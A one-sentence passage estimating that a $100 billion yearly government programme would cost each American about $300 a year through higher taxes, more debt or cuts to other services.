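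If the government paid instead, a programme of $100 billion a year would cost each American about $300 a year, through higher taxes, more public debt or cuts to other services.
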